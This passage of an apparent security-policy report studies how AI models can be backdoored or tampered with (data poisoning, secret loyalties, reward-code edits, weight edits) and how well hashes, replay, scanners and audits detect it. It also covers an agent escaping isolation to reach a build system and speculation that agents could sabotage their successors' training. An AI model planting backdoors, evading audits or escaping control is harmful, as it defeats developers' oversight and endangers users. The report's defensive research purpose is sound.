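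The backdoor survived all three stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after the final stage. The rate rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in a larger one and 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter one. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on standard tests.

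Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. That is a fair measure of the risk when thousands of people use a model every day, but the chance on a single attempt is lower. The success rate also depends on the trigger. It was 92.7% for file paths containing a particular company's name, which can occur naturally on that company's computers, and 10.5% for an odd string of characters that the attacker has to plant.

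The experiment also left out filtering, the step where a real attack is most likely to fail. The researchers added the poison directly to a corpus that others had already cleaned, so the results do not show how much of it a developer's filters would have removed. Banerjee and Aarne describe pre-training poisoning as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the text gets past the filters, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect.

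It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. A share of 0.1% means 100 million tokens in this experiment, but it would mean 15 billion in a corpus the size of the one behind the first Apertus models, and publishing that much poison unnoticed would be a huge undertaking. But the largest model still produced the command occasionally when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data, which is about 500,000 tokens, or a handful of novels. Together with the result from Souly and colleagues, this suggests that a determined individual could plant a behavior in a model, though perhaps not one that appears reliably.

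### Poisoning post-training data

An insider who can read the developer's data filters can write poisoned training data designed to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because the companies expect attacks to come from outside.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The experiments are in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Northeastern University and Microsoft that shares three authors with the post. The team used two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 solved programming tasks as clean training data. They mixed in examples where the agent responded to a trigger hidden in a tool's output by deleting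 the user's files, leaking the user's commands or opening the computer to remote control.

The attack required a large proportion of poisoned training data. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data, but never in five ordinary software projects that the models had not seen. With one for every four, it worked in 33% to 63% of trials on those projects, and with one for every two, in 84% to 95%. The poisoned examples also had to include reasoning in which the model openly acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the success rate on the unseen projects fell to 1% or less.

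An insider could hardly slip this into a large company's dataset unnoticed. It is more realistic for someone who controls a whole training run, like the attacker Syros and colleagues had in mind, who trains a model, publishes it and hopes that others will use it. The results are therefore as relevant to replacing a checkpoint as to poisoning a developer's data. Subtler methods exist, and Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data.

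Poisoned training also made the models worse at programming, which might have exposed the attack. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks repaired much of the damage and left the backdoor intact. The 4-billion model's score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning, then rose to 35.6%, above its starting point, while the attack's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's score on a benchmark of real software bugs dropped from 54.3% to 47.4% and did not recover, mainly because the model kept running out of time. A developer who compared it with the clean version would have seen a difference but would not necessarily have suspected tampering.

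The 0.1% that worked in pre-training and the 25% or more needed here are not directly comparable. The pre-training study allowed 32 attempts per request, and its best result relied on a trigger that fits naturally into what the user asks. The gap also does not show that post-training is safer, because an insider at that stage knows what the developer will do to the data, whereas an outsider who poisons the web does not.

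### Altering filters, reward signals and training code

An attacker can also change the training process instead of the data or the weights. Weakening a filter lets in poisoned data that the developer would have discarded. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to do whatever earns a high score, so changing the scoring code changes what it learns. In the attack Syros and colleagues describe, the attacker can adjust the reward to control how reliably the backdoor works. A bug in the training code can waste weeks of computing time without making the model disloyal.

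Researchers have published much less about this route than about poisoned data, partly because it depends on the details of private systems. It may still suit a patient insider best. The change can be a few lines long, and it looks like the mistakes honest engineers make all the time. If a colleague finds it, the culprit can call it a bug and fix it. Otherwise, the developer's own machines produce the altered weights, and its staff save and approve them.

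Banerjee and Aarne list AI agents with their own goals, as well as people, among the possible attackers. They worry that such an agent might interfere with the training of its successor, though they thought the models of the time probably lacked the ability. Agents now write most of the code at some leading developers, so an agent that had the ability would usually have the opportunity.

Changes to the reward code are hard to cover in a test's definition of tampering. If someone replaces or edits a model, the stored file differs from the one the developer approved, and a referee can point to the difference. But when the reward code has been changed, the stored file is exactly what the developer's pipeline produced, and there may be no clean version to compare it with. A test that defined tampering as a change to a checkpoint would exclude both changes to the reward code and all poisoned data.

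### Cases outside the laboratory

No public case involves an attacker editing the stored weights of a leading company's model. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack, according to Pogorelec. This is only mildly reassuring, since Microsoft published the method in November 2026, and the victim of a working backdoor has nothing to report until somebody uses it. The known incidents involve public data, training jobs, standing instructions and software builds. For each, we can ask whether a test that failed a site only for losing its weights would have caught the problem.

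#### Planted text and DeepSeek R1

In the clearest real-world example of data poisoning, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on the repositories, and that the planted text later allowed users to get around the model's safety rules. The account comes from the researcher and a co-author. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm how the text reached the model or how much of the effect it caused.

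If the account is right, one person without inside access altered the behaviour of a widely used model. A theft test would not have detected this, and neither would a broader test in which a red team tried to break into DeepSeek's network, because DeepSeek collected the text itself. To test the relevant defence, testers would have to put marked documents where the developer gathers its data, then look for them further down the pipeline.

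#### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. It denied press reports that the interference had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to unconfirmed accounts, the intern put malicious code in shared checkpoint files and secretly changed colleagues' training code, which would combine two of the routes above.

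The accusation is of sabotage rather than subversion, and theft tests don't cover this kind of sabotage. An intern on a research team needs to start training jobs and open shared files, so the role required the access. Nothing had to leave the company, so even a perfect limit on outgoing data would have made no difference. A red team that started from an intern's account and failed to copy any weights would have passed the site.

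#### Grok's system prompt

Twice in 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission. The model receives these instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation. In February, a senior xAI engineer said that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change that had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish the prompts, require review of every change and monitor Grok around the clock.

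The xAI employee rewrote the model's instructions but did not tamper with its weights, data or training pipeline, so xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old text. A test for theft would have missed this, as would a test that looked only for altered weights. Still, if a developer lets a single employee rewrite the instructions for a product with millions of users, it is reasonable to ask whether one employee could also replace the model's checkpoint.

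Users caught both changes quickly because the results were conspicuous. In May, Grok raised the subject when users asked about baseball, among other things. A more careful employee could have confined the instruction to a few topics, and the episode might have lasted much longer. Users can't be relied on to notice subtler tampering like this.

#### SolarWinds

The best precedent for a hidden change comes from ordinary software. SolarWinds sells a network-management program called Orion. In 2019 hackers broke into the system that builds Orion. The US government later identified them as Russian foreign intelligence. They installed a program that waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for an altered version while the build ran, and then put the original back. An engineer who checked the stored source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

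SolarWinds signed the finished product with its own valid certificate and sent it to customers from March 2020. Up to 18,000 of them installed it. The hackers broke further into a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The signature correctly showed that the software came from SolarWinds and had not been changed since it was signed, but customers could not use it to detect the changes the hackers had made earlier, during the build.

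A developer that signs a model poisoned during training is in much the same position as SolarWinds, but the differences mostly favour the attacker. Investigators could take the altered Orion file apart and read what it did, but nobody can yet read a model's behaviour from its weights in the same way. SolarWinds could also build a clean version from the original source within days, whereas retraining a leading model takes months and a great deal of money.

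A test of whether hackers could steal Orion's source code would not have revealed the more important weakness, that they could alter the software while it was being built. A theft from one of Orion's customers eventually exposed the operation. FireEye, a security company, discovered in late 2020 that someone had stolen its hacking tools, and traced the intrusion back to the Orion update. By then the altered software had been in circulation for about nine months. It might have stayed there longer if the hackers had left FireEye alone, or if they had wanted only to disrupt their targets at some later date.

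#### An AI agent and a blocked build

An accident in July 2026 nearly led to a similar attack. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that an agent obtained limited permission to change source code and tried to start an automated build. Hugging Face's defences blocked the attempt, and no public file changed.

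Like the SolarWinds hackers, the agent had gained write access to the code and could reach a build system. A control on who may start a build stopped the agent. A test that counts only theft does not examine that control, and would have given the same result if the build had gone ahead.

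## How well can tampering be detected?

Developers can reliably detect a change to a finished model file if they recorded a fingerprint of the file beforehand. They are much worse at telling whether a model was already compromised when they approved it. Checking a fingerprint doesn't require understanding what the model does, but finding a backdoor in an approved model requires searching the training data, the model's behaviour or its weights, usually without knowing what to look for.

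### Checking that a file is the approved one

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing even one weight produces a completely different one. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given file's hash. A developer can use this to catch a swapped checkpoint:

1. The developer tests a checkpoint, approves it and computes its hash.
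2. Authorised staff sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that the hash is the one they signed.
3. The developer enters the hash in a provenance record, a protected log of the data, code and approvals that produced the checkpoint.
4. Before a server loads the model, software hashes the stored file again and compares the result with the signed hash.
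5. If the two differ, the server refuses to load the file and alerts the security team.

The list of hashes needs a signature because an intruder who can overwrite a checkpoint can often overwrite an unsigned list as well. The provenance record guards against a subtler swap, in which the intruder restores an older checkpoint whose safety training was incomplete. The older file may have its own valid signature, but the record shows that nobody approved it for release.

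Small edits fail this check as surely as large ones, so it would catch even those in *TrojanMaxxing*.

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run their proposed in-service check through a hardware-enforced channel. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the server could disable the check, or alter the weights in memory after the file has passed. For training data, they recommend write-once storage and periodic hashing.

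Legitimate changes to a model make tampering harder to detect. When a developer compresses a model for release, the compressed file has a new hash, so the provenance record has to link it to the original. Compression takes much less time than training, so a second team could repeat it on separate machines and compare the results.

A properly run hash check should catch practically every change made to the file after approval, but it can't detect earlier changes. Signatures have the same limit. In the SolarWinds case, attackers altered the software before it was signed, so the signature was valid.

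### Checking weights during training

Each training update changes nearly all of a model's weights. Nobody knows the correct new weights until the machines have computed them, so no stable reference hash exists. The developer can still hash each saved checkpoint and confirm that the next stage starts from the same file. But if an intruder alters the weights in memory just before a save, the developer will hash and sign the altered version.

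Replicable training would make tampering easier to detect. The developer would record the starting weights, code, settings, exact order of the data and seeds for any random choices. An auditor could then repeat part of the run on trusted machines. If the result matched the saved checkpoint exactly, the auditor could rule out a hidden change to the weights during that part. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach promising but say it needs more research.

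Replaying takes a lot of computation, though. Suppose a run has 100,000 updates and the developer saves a checkpoint after every 1,000. Repeating one of the 100 intervals at random takes about 1% of the original computation and gives a 1% chance of catching an intruder who tampered in a single interval. For a 50% chance, the auditor would have to repeat half the run. An auditor with reason to suspect a particular interval could get much better odds by repeating that one.

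Another difficulty is that two training runs with the same inputs can give different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a machine kept only three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total would round to 101. A large training run divides its sums among thousands of chips, which may not finish in the same order each time. Developers can fix the order, but this usually slows training.

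Rounding differences are tiny at first, but they accumulate, and any difference changes the hash. The auditor then has to accept a near match and decide how close it must be, which gives an attacker some room to hide an edit. An auditor might still be able to tell the two apart, because rounding differences should affect weights throughout the model, while a targeted edit affects only a few.

Storage is also a problem. The fullest record that Banerjee and Aarne describe would contain the weights before and after every update, the data used and the intermediate calculations. For a model of 2 terabytes, 100,000 updates would produce 200,000 terabytes of weights alone. Saving one checkpoint in every 1,000 would reduce this to 200 terabytes, which a large developer could easily store, but an auditor would then have to replay 1,000 updates at a time.

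Even a perfect replay shows only that the recorded data and code produced the checkpoint. If the data contained poison, the replay reproduces the backdoor. It also reproduces the effects of a reward function that an insider altered and a colleague approved by mistake. The altered code's hash will match the approved version, so somebody has to understand the code to catch the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to authorise each update to the data filters and recording it in a tamper-proof log. The same rule could cover reward code.

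### Screening training data

Data filters have to be extremely accurate because a model can learn a backdoor from so little text. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough. Banerjee and Aarne apply that figure to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, an attacker could still get enough through by planting 287 million tokens, about 0.0003% of the total. If it removed 99%, 29 million tokens would be enough.

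This calculation extrapolates from much smaller models. It also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, though a filter that recognises one poisoned document may well recognise all the similar ones. But it leaves out the clean text lost to false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of that text would throw away a trillion tokens.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how well an AI monitor could find poison in a post-training dataset. They trained Alibaba's open Qwen models to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged extreme action, such as political violence. Otherwise it was meant to behave normally. In three of the datasets, poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total, and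 the rest were ordinary chats.

The monitor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, it gave seven conversations the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of the three was.

Lamerton and Roger conclude that this kind of monitoring is reliable, but such small numbers don't support that. A sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave most of them less than the highest rating. It also gave the highest rating to two ordinary conversations in every sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, a dataset of a million conversations would produce roughly 20,000 false alarms. If 250 of the conversations were poisoned and the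 monitor caught a third of them, reviewers would have to separate about 80 real cases from those false alarms.

These poisoned conversations were also conspicuous, since they encouraged people to commit extreme acts. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents poison that looks harmless. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes text that seems unrelated to it, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that text. Subliminal learning normally works only if both models come from the same base model, but the poison in *Phantom Transfer* works regardless of which model wrote the text and which one trains on it.

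The attack survived all 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tried on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They also used the attack to plant behaviours that a password activates. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an AI judge could not filter out the poison even when told how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce, which real defenders will rarely know.

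Screening still makes crude attacks harder, and developers can test whether their filters work by planting samples the filters should catch. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. It would reveal that someone had weakened or replaced a filter, but only for the kinds of poison the developer thought to plant. For synthetic data, they also recommend recording which model wrote each sample. If a developer later discovers that one of its models was compromised, it can trace the data that model produced.

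### Testing behaviour

Auditors can also question the model and look for suspicious answers. Lamerton and Roger did this with their secretly loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in conversations designed to activate it, and at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations without the activating condition.

The auditors could control what went into the model and how its answer began, but could not inspect its weights or training data. They used five techniques:

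- asking the model about its loyalties
- writing the start of its answer
- writing the start of its private reasoning
- having it continue text outside the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew and checked apparent detections by hand.

| What the auditors knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
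| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what activates this loyalty, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| Also whom it favours, but not what activates it | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, but the zeros appeared for all seven trained models and all five techniques, a total of 1,050 answers at each level of knowledge. Asking directly worked about as well as any other technique, but only when the auditors already knew which politician to ask about.

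Reducing the poisoned share of the training data did not prevent the loyalty. With poison fractions of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, it appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the conversations meant to activate it. Auditors who knew the politician's name detected it at most 3.3% of the time. But Lamerton and Roger reduced the share by adding clean data and kept exposures to poisoned examples roughly constant, at about 48,000, so the experiment doesn't show that a few examples are enough to create a loyalty. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples in the same set-up.

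Another test used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and scores the results. When Petri was given the politician's name and the activating condition, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before it was trained to be loyal. So even auditors with the right suspicion need a clean model or a different name for comparison. When auditors used the five manual techniques with full knowledge, the favoured politician's name produced the behaviour 18% of the time, against 4% to 8% for four other names.

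These results may make auditing look harder than it is. The loyalty did not activate reliably in unfamiliar kinds of conversation, so the auditors sometimes had nothing to find. An unreliable loyalty would also be less useful to an attacker. But an attacker with better training data could probably make it more reliable, and Lamerton and Roger did not test whether this would also make it easier to detect.

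Auditors with more access have done better. In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. In their account of the research, Lamerton and Roger similarly report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but that auditors could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into more recognisable features.

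The game's results are encouraging, but its model was probably easier to audit than one with a narrow backdoor, because the hidden objective affected many ordinary answers. All four teams also examined the same altered model, so the game did not measure how often they would have wrongly flagged an unaltered one.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

An auditor who has a model's weights can run it in unusual ways and inspect its internal activity. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, clean version of the model or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

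The scanner gives the model the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that keep recurring in the output. For each candidate string, it checks whether adding the string to ordinary questions has three effects that triggers tend to have:

- The model pays less attention to the connection between the string and the rest of the question.
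- Its answer becomes more predictable.
- Its answer moves away from what it would normally say.

Finally, the scanner flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough. The candidate doesn't have to be the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that responded to a trigger by repeating a fixed phrase, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result for a tool that needs so little information, but with so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five.

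The scanner also depends on a guess about what the backdoor does. To score the coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that finds security flaws in code. A backdoor that made a model recommend the wrong medicine would require a different scoring method. The researchers expect the scanner to have difficulty with triggers that depend on context, and with models that attackers have trained to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

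*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the memorisation step works for such triggers. It examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was not a test of Microsoft's full scanner, which starts from the formatting marker and uses many settings. Still, a model with no fixed trigger phrase may have no particular phrase to leak.

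#### When the auditor knows what to fear

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and tested whether auditors could find the trigger that sets off a model's bad behaviour. The auditors had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean version of the model. The simplest effective search added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to a set of test questions and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour followed. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more elaborate methods, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered the real one.

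The 14 out of 28 is a generous estimate, because Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger among the candidates. An auditor can try every possible one-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token triggers. The search also produced many false alarms. In one model meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random candidates made it label them safe, so the real trigger hardly stood out.

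Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false alarms by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the part of the model responsible for the safe behaviour. They also noticed that some backdoored models scored up to ten points differently from clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. A developer could use this difference as a warning sign, but only if they have a clean version of the model trained in the same way.

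Triggers based on meaning are even harder to detect. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad action and tried to find the situation that would trigger it, such as the date being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Some reported detection rates are much higher, but they come from an easier task, detecting a backdoor when the prompt already contains its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of prompts with and without a trigger in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Neither method would reveal the backdoor to an auditor who cannot find the trigger.

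#### The TrojAI programme

The longest effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme focused on trained models because organisations often get models from others and cannot examine how they were made.

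*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting tampering. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a reference set, but it was much less effective on large ones. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger by working backwards from changes in the model's behaviour. This took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

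The programme also found that ordinary models develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit this association even though nobody planted it. A detector that flags such a model has found a real flaw but no evidence of tampering. These weaknesses are therefore a serious source of false alarms in tests of whether an intruder changed a model.

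Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. That seems too strong given the success of Microsoft's scanner with fixed triggers, but it fairly describes the harder cases. Reese and colleagues also found no way to remove a backdoor with certainty while keeping the model's normal performance.

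### Do direct edits leave forensic signs?

The "clear forensic signatures" that Banerjee and Aarne expect from direct changes to weights are signs of crude damage, such as an unusual number of zeros or a jump in the error rate. Neither would expose the small edits in Lazarus and *TrojanMaxxing*, because developers measure error rates on ordinary text, where the trigger doesn't appear. Microsoft's scanner might not help much either, because it looks for poisoning examples that the model has memorised, and someone who edits weights directly never trains the model on any.

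Comparing the file's hash with that of a clean copy would show whether the file had changed, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would show exactly where. It is harder to determine what the change does. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to read backdoors from such differences. They trained backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter model, compared the result with the original, and translated the main differences into ranked lists of words.

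Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method put a word that revealed the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For example, if a model brought up whales when a prompt contained the trigger, "whale" would count as a success. They stress that this measures how informative the lists are and is not a detection rate, because a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for. They also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding the trigger ranked it just as high in those models, so the trigger's appearance in the list did not prove there was a backdoor.

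An attacker can also evade the comparison. Rearranging a model's internal units leaves its behaviour the same but makes almost all the weights look different, which hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. Methods that compare the two models' activity or outputs still worked. But they failed when the attacker had trained the model to behave just like the original on ordinary text, so no single method withstood both tricks.

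These experiments involved further training, which changes weights throughout a model. A small direct edit might be easier to interpret. Since Lazarus uses about one neuron per token, an investigator with the original model could probably see which neurons had changed and read the attacker's command from them.

The comparison is much less useful if the edit happened during training. Nearly every weight changes between one saved checkpoint and the next, so a few thousand malicious changes would be mixed in with billions of legitimate ones. Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore holds for crude damage, but it holds for small edits only when the developer has a clean copy of the same checkpoint.

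The best check depends on how the attacker altered the model:

| Route | Check most likely to catch it | Stage at which it works | Unknown at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a checkpoint | Comparing the file's hash with the signed provenance record | In storage, at loading and in service | Whether an intruder who reaches the servers could also disable the check |
| Editing weights | The same hash check for an approved file; replaying part of the run for weights still in training | After approval; during training | Whether auditors can tell a small edit from rounding differences, and how much of a run they can afford to replay |
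| Poisoning pre-training data | Screening the data, then scanning checkpoints for fixed triggers | Before pre-training; after each training stage | How much poison filters miss, how much a very large model needs, and whether scanners work on such models |
| Poisoning post-training data | Logging every change to the data, then auditing the data and weights together | Before and after post-training | How often auditors with full access find a narrow secret loyalty, and whether anything catches poison like Phantom Transfer |
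| Altering filters, reward signals or training code | Independent review of every change; planted samples to test the filters | Before the change takes effect; during data screening | How often reviewers mistake a malicious change for an honest one, especially when AI agents write most of the code |

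## How do other security tests score harm when nothing is stolen?

People in other fields have long tested for sabotage and tampering. The most useful precedents are mock attacks on nuclear plants, tests of security seals, international nuclear inspections and simulated cyber attacks on banks. The important questions about each are what counts as failure, who knows what really happened, and whether the test can score a change that nobody noticed.

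### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines two "design basis threats", the kinds of attack that nuclear sites must be able to stop. One is radiological sabotage, which means damaging a site in a way that could release radiation, and the other is theft or diversion of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) generally applies the sabotage threat to power reactors and both threats to Category I facilities, the fuel plants that handle the most sensitive material.

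The current rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes nearly identical attackers for theft and sabotage. Both threats include well-trained people who are willing to die, help from insiders, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. But thieves have to get the material out, which gives guards a second chance to stop them, whereas saboteurs can succeed without leaving the building.

Every three years the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests each nuclear power plant with a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock adversary force attacks the site. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the normal guards stay on duty while a second team of guards fights the attackers. Both sides use blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that registers hits. The attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to cause an accident,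 then simulate destroying it. This can show that someone with explosives could have reached a pump, for example, without requiring anyone to damage it.

To win, the attackers must destroy a whole "target set". This is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If a target set consists of two pumps and the guards save one, the plant has succeeded. The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines three verdicts:

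| Verdict | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The plant protected the target set from simulated destruction and compromise | Inspectors deal with any lesser failings under the ordinary rules |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or compromised every part of the target set in simulation | A "Green" finding, the least serious grade; a review of the plant's corrective measures; another exercise run by the commission |
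| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so badly that inspectors cannot determine the outcome | A review of corrective measures, an inspection of an exercise the plant runs itself, or another exercise run by the commission |

An exercise can be indeterminate even if the guards win. One example in the rules is a plant whose guards stop the attackers with methods that its plan and training did not anticipate. The exercise was meant to test the plan, and a win by improvisation is little evidence that the plan works.

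In early 2026, NRC staff wrote that, even after two decades, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in written security plans. This is good evidence for testing AI developers rather than only reading their policies. But the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the commission in 2025 to stop leading the exercises, and the staff have proposed giving plants a bigger role in writing the scenarios. The commission has also cut the number of exercises per inspection from two to one. A plant that would lose to one in three such attacks has a 67% chance of passing one exercise, compared with a 44% chance of passing two.

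The analogy with AI is limited because destruction is visible. A plant's operators would soon notice the loss of a pump, so the exercise only has to establish whether attackers could reach it. Someone who alters a checkpoint also has to escape notice, and an exercise that ends when the attackers reach their target cannot measure that. Discovering a destroyed pump an hour later doesn't prevent the accident, but a developer who discovers an altered checkpoint before using it can restore a clean copy. It would therefore be too harsh to fail a developer merely because the red team changed a file.

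### Opening a seal without the inspector noticing

Security seals are a closer match. A seal should show whether somebody has been inside a container, even though it doesn't keep anyone out. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) counts a seal as defeated if an attacker gets in without leaving evidence that the normal inspection can detect. Cutting off the seal doesn't count, because the inspector will see that it is missing or broken.

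Johnston and Garcia were on a team that spent years attacking seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In the 1996 study they defeated all 94 types they examined, from adhesive tape to electronic devices. Their 132 attacks took 4.3 minutes on average and cost $56. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals, and again every seal failed.

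*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that Johnston's team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 attacks. One practised person, using the fastest attack on each seal, needed a median of 43 seconds. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, and low-tech methods also defeated seals in nuclear use. Johnston later worked with a similar team at another US laboratory, Argonne National Laboratory. That team's brochure, *Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team* (2012), lists seals and nuclear safeguards among its specialities.

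These results show that skilled attackers can open and restore seals quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how often attackers would fool inspectors. The team tried only 14% of the 393 attacks on real users or inspectors, and only half of those trials were rigorous blind or double-blind tests. For another 52%, the team demonstrated or described the attack and the users agreed it would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to consult and relied on its own experience. The 393 attacks also include only those the team considered successful, so a miss rate can't be calculated from them.

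Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, write that good tests of seals are rare. Sponsors seldom pay for thorough blind tests. Inspectors who know about a test are unusually alert and often depart from their routine, and managers tend to send their best inspectors. As a result, seals look better in tests than they are in everyday use.

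Testers also have to count false alarms. An inspector who rejected every seal would never miss an attack, so the sample should include seals that nobody has touched. Johnston and Garcia consider false alarms about as harmful as misses in most uses, but more tolerable when a reliable forensic examination can check the seal afterwards. An AI developer can resolve a false alarm about an approved checkpoint with a hash check, but it could lose months of training to a false alarm about a backdoor planted earlier.

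The Los Alamos team also graded each defeat by the most thorough inspection it would survive:

1. the usual or recommended inspection
2. an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal
3. opening the seal and carefully examining it inside and out
4. analysis with the best forensic techniques available

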